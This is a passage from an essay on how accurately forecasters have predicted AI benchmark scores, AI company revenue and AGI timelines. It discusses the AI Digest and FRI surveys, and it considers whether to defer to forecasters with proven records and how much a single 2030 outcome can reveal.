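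Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when the outcome is less likely to embarrass them. This would explain why the worried participants were extreme only about distant dates. But someone could also reasonably expect a few ordinary years followed by very fast change, so the pattern doesn't prove bias.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Forecasts made one year ahead did better. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict AI benchmark scores and other outcomes for the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 respondents, recruited mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave such machines more than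 a 10% chance of leading to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction.

| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering; a human expert baseline scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
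| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high for SWE-bench Verified, and too low for OSWorld and especially Cybench. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high Cybench scores because they might suggest that the companies' models could carry out cyberattacks.

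Pooling worked well on the FrontierMath question partly by luck. Some people answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, and others answered afterwards. The median of the earlier forecasts was about 30% too low and the median of the later ones was about 10% too high, so combining them offset some of the error.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge accuracy. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that question never resolved.

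The respondents' largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that doesn't fully explain the error. The companies' combined annualised revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. The respondents expected unusually fast AI progress, yet they badly underestimated AI companies' sales growth and overestimated how much the public would worry.

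Some respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained it, close to the 80% that good calibration would produce, but for revenue only 58% did. Because everyone answering a question was forecasting the same outcome, the 906 ranges depend on just seven results.

Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the five benchmarks than those who expected them later. Their average score was −0.014, compared with 0.059 for the later group (higher is better). The difference was not statistically significant, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. A year of benchmark results therefore gave almost no evidence about whose AGI date to trust.

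### FRI's current panel

FRI's continuing panel also answers short-term questions in monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that these surveys include the general public as well as experts and superforecasters. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but a few of its forecasts already seem to underestimate the pace of AI progress.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That matched the median expert's 2030 forecast almost five years early, and it means the 2026 question can't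 resolve below 33%.

The experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but by less than the comparison with 2030 suggests, because the set had only 15 problems. The median forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of FRI's post pointed out that at the time of the survey the four best models had each solved one problem, and had solved three between them. The best score among several models on such a small test also tends to be a lucky one.

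In April and May 2026 the panel forecast another measure, from the research organisation METR. It estimates the length of the longest software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. The estimate was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. FRI reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median and less than half an hour below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

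The panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives the medians as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, FRI thought the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. AI would still have to pull ahead, and Good Judgment disputes the comparison, so this forecast hasn't failed yet. The gap has also nearly closed in a separate Metaculus contest, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026).

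Forecasters have made similar errors on biological risk. In July 2025, FRI released a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts expected AI to reach one critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but AI had already reached it in early 2025.

### Errors that pooling can't remove

Forecasters had also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU before FRI's tournament. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, held in mid-2021, in which superforecasters made this mistake. They made it again in his follow-up contest for 2023, after they had seen the first results. Machine-learning experts underestimated progress by even more than the superforecasters did. In FRI's tournament, the experts came closer than the superforecasters, but both groups still underestimated progress.

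Averaging can't remove an error that all the forecasters share, and extremizing the forecasts, which pushes them away from 50%, would have made this error worse. Extremizing by a factor of 1.5 would have lowered the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad to 0.4% and raised the log score from 3.8 to 5.6.

Shifting everyone's log-odds can correct a shared error, but the size and direction of the shift have to be estimated from similar questions. For example, the correction fitted to the 1,401 geopolitical forecasters would have lowered the superforecasters' average on the four AI questions from 9.7% to 3.6%.

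Someone could instead correct the superforecasters' AI forecasts upwards. Raising 9.7% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9.3. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the same correction would raise that to about 9%, still well short of Samotsvety's 30% for its own definition of AGI by 2030. There is also no particular reason to think that forecasters whose odds were off by a factor of 9.3 on test scores are off by the same factor on AGI.

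### From test scores to AGI

AI can do well on a benchmark without being able to do the job the benchmark resembles. RE-Bench is meant to track how far AI can automate AI research, but its seven tasks are tidy, give quick feedback and mostly involve doing one thing at a time. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many people's work at once. A forecaster who predicted the RE-Bench score perfectly could still be wrong by decades about when AI will replace the researchers.

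Two people can also expect the same benchmark scores and disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If AI scores higher than expected next year, Lifland might reasonably move his date earlier, while Erdil could barely move his.

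Revenue is a better guide to whether AI will transform the economy, because customers pay for systems they find useful. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue, which is some evidence that AI is spreading faster than even optimists expected. But $30 billion a year is a tiny fraction of the world economy, and companies can sell a lot of software that helps workers without replacing them.

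Most of the forecasters in these studies expected AI to improve on tests more slowly than it did. This is a reason to move AGI dates somewhat earlier if they depended on slow progress on tests. It gives little reason to change the dates of people who already expected fast progress on tests and think the remaining obstacles lie elsewhere. Samotsvety didn't publish the short-term expectations behind its January 2023 timelines, so it's unclear how far this adjustment applies to them.

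### Whether to defer to proven forecasters

Someone with no expertise in AI has to trust other people's forecasts, and clever people argue persuasively for dates as far apart as 2030 and 2080. A public record of accurate forecasts is one of the few credentials that doesn't depend on being persuasive. Good forecasters tend to stay good, and the best can forecast further ahead than ordinary ones. In FRI's tournament, subject experts were no more accurate than superforecasters overall, and the public was much worse. Proven forecasters do make mistakes about AI, but those mistakes are on record, so a reader can allow for them in a way that isn't possible with an essayist who has never written down a probability. On this view, a reader who overrules a panel of proven forecasters because an argument sounds convincing is relying on untested judgement.

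The case against deferring to forecasters on AGI starts with their records, which come from questions with clear answers and deadlines a few months away. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) argues that such questions don't represent messy real-world situations, and AGI is particularly messy because people can't agree on what would count. Forecasters on ordinary questions regularly learn that they were wrong and adjust, but nobody has received such feedback on a forecast of AGI by 2050. Karger and colleagues, who include the co-founder of the Good Judgment Project, acknowledge limits on how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

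The forecasters' record on AI also counts against them. They underestimated the same benchmarks in several contests, and even across all subjects, the tournament's median forecast couldn't be shown to beat a trend line. Deferring to groups with proven records doesn't settle questions about AGI, because those groups disagree so much about it. A commenter on FRI's tournament noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, both with strong records, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. A reader has to choose which group to follow, probably by judging their arguments, which deference was supposed to avoid.

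The case against deferring to forecasters is stronger for AGI dates. A good record is a reason to take a forecaster's reasoning seriously and to prefer their view to that of someone with no record, but it doesn't justify treating their 30% for AGI by 2030 as being as reliable as their 30% for an election next spring. Deference makes more sense for questions about AI over the next year, provided that the reader checks the forecast against the current trend.

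### How little one date will settle

In 2030, many people will check whose AGI forecasts were right. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance of AGI by then, another gave 10%, and you thought beforehand that each was equally likely to have the right probability.

| Outcome by 2030 | Evidence favours | Ratio | Your new probability for that forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | The one who said 30% | 0.30 / 0.10 = 3 to 1 | 75% |
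| AGI doesn't arrive | The one who said 10% | 0.90 / 0.70 = 1.3 to 1 | 56% |

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2030 also gives a 70% chance that it won't arrive by then, so its absence wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, though people will say it does. If another forecaster gives 10% and a reader finds the two equally credible beforehand, AGI's absence should raise the reader's confidence in the lower forecast only from 50% to 56%. This is also the likelier result, since the two forecasts average to a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. It would take about nine independent results like it to favour the lower forecaster by 10 to 1, and the 2030 question will supply only one.

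FRI's tournament asked forecasters how likely Bostrom was to affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and domain experts gave 9%, according to FRI's 2025 post (its earlier summary gave 3% for the experts). If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, and someone who had put 50% on the superforecasters being the better guide should move to 52%.

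Many near-term questions could tell us more about which forecasters are accurate than one distant date could. If one forecaster says 60% and another says 40% on each of a series of independent questions, and one of them has the correct probabilities, the results should on average favour that forecaster by 10 to 1 after about 28 questions. Some of the tournament's other questions for 2030 may help, because they cover employment in rich countries and the share of the US economy that comes from software and information services, which are more closely related to economic transformation than test scores are.

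But this only works where the forecasters disagree, and the tournament's two camps mostly agreed about the near term. In 2024, FRI tried to find questions about AI risk that would divide forecasters. It used "conditional trees", which link a distant outcome to earlier events that would change people's estimates of it, and reported that the resulting questions were more informative than those on existing forecasting platforms.
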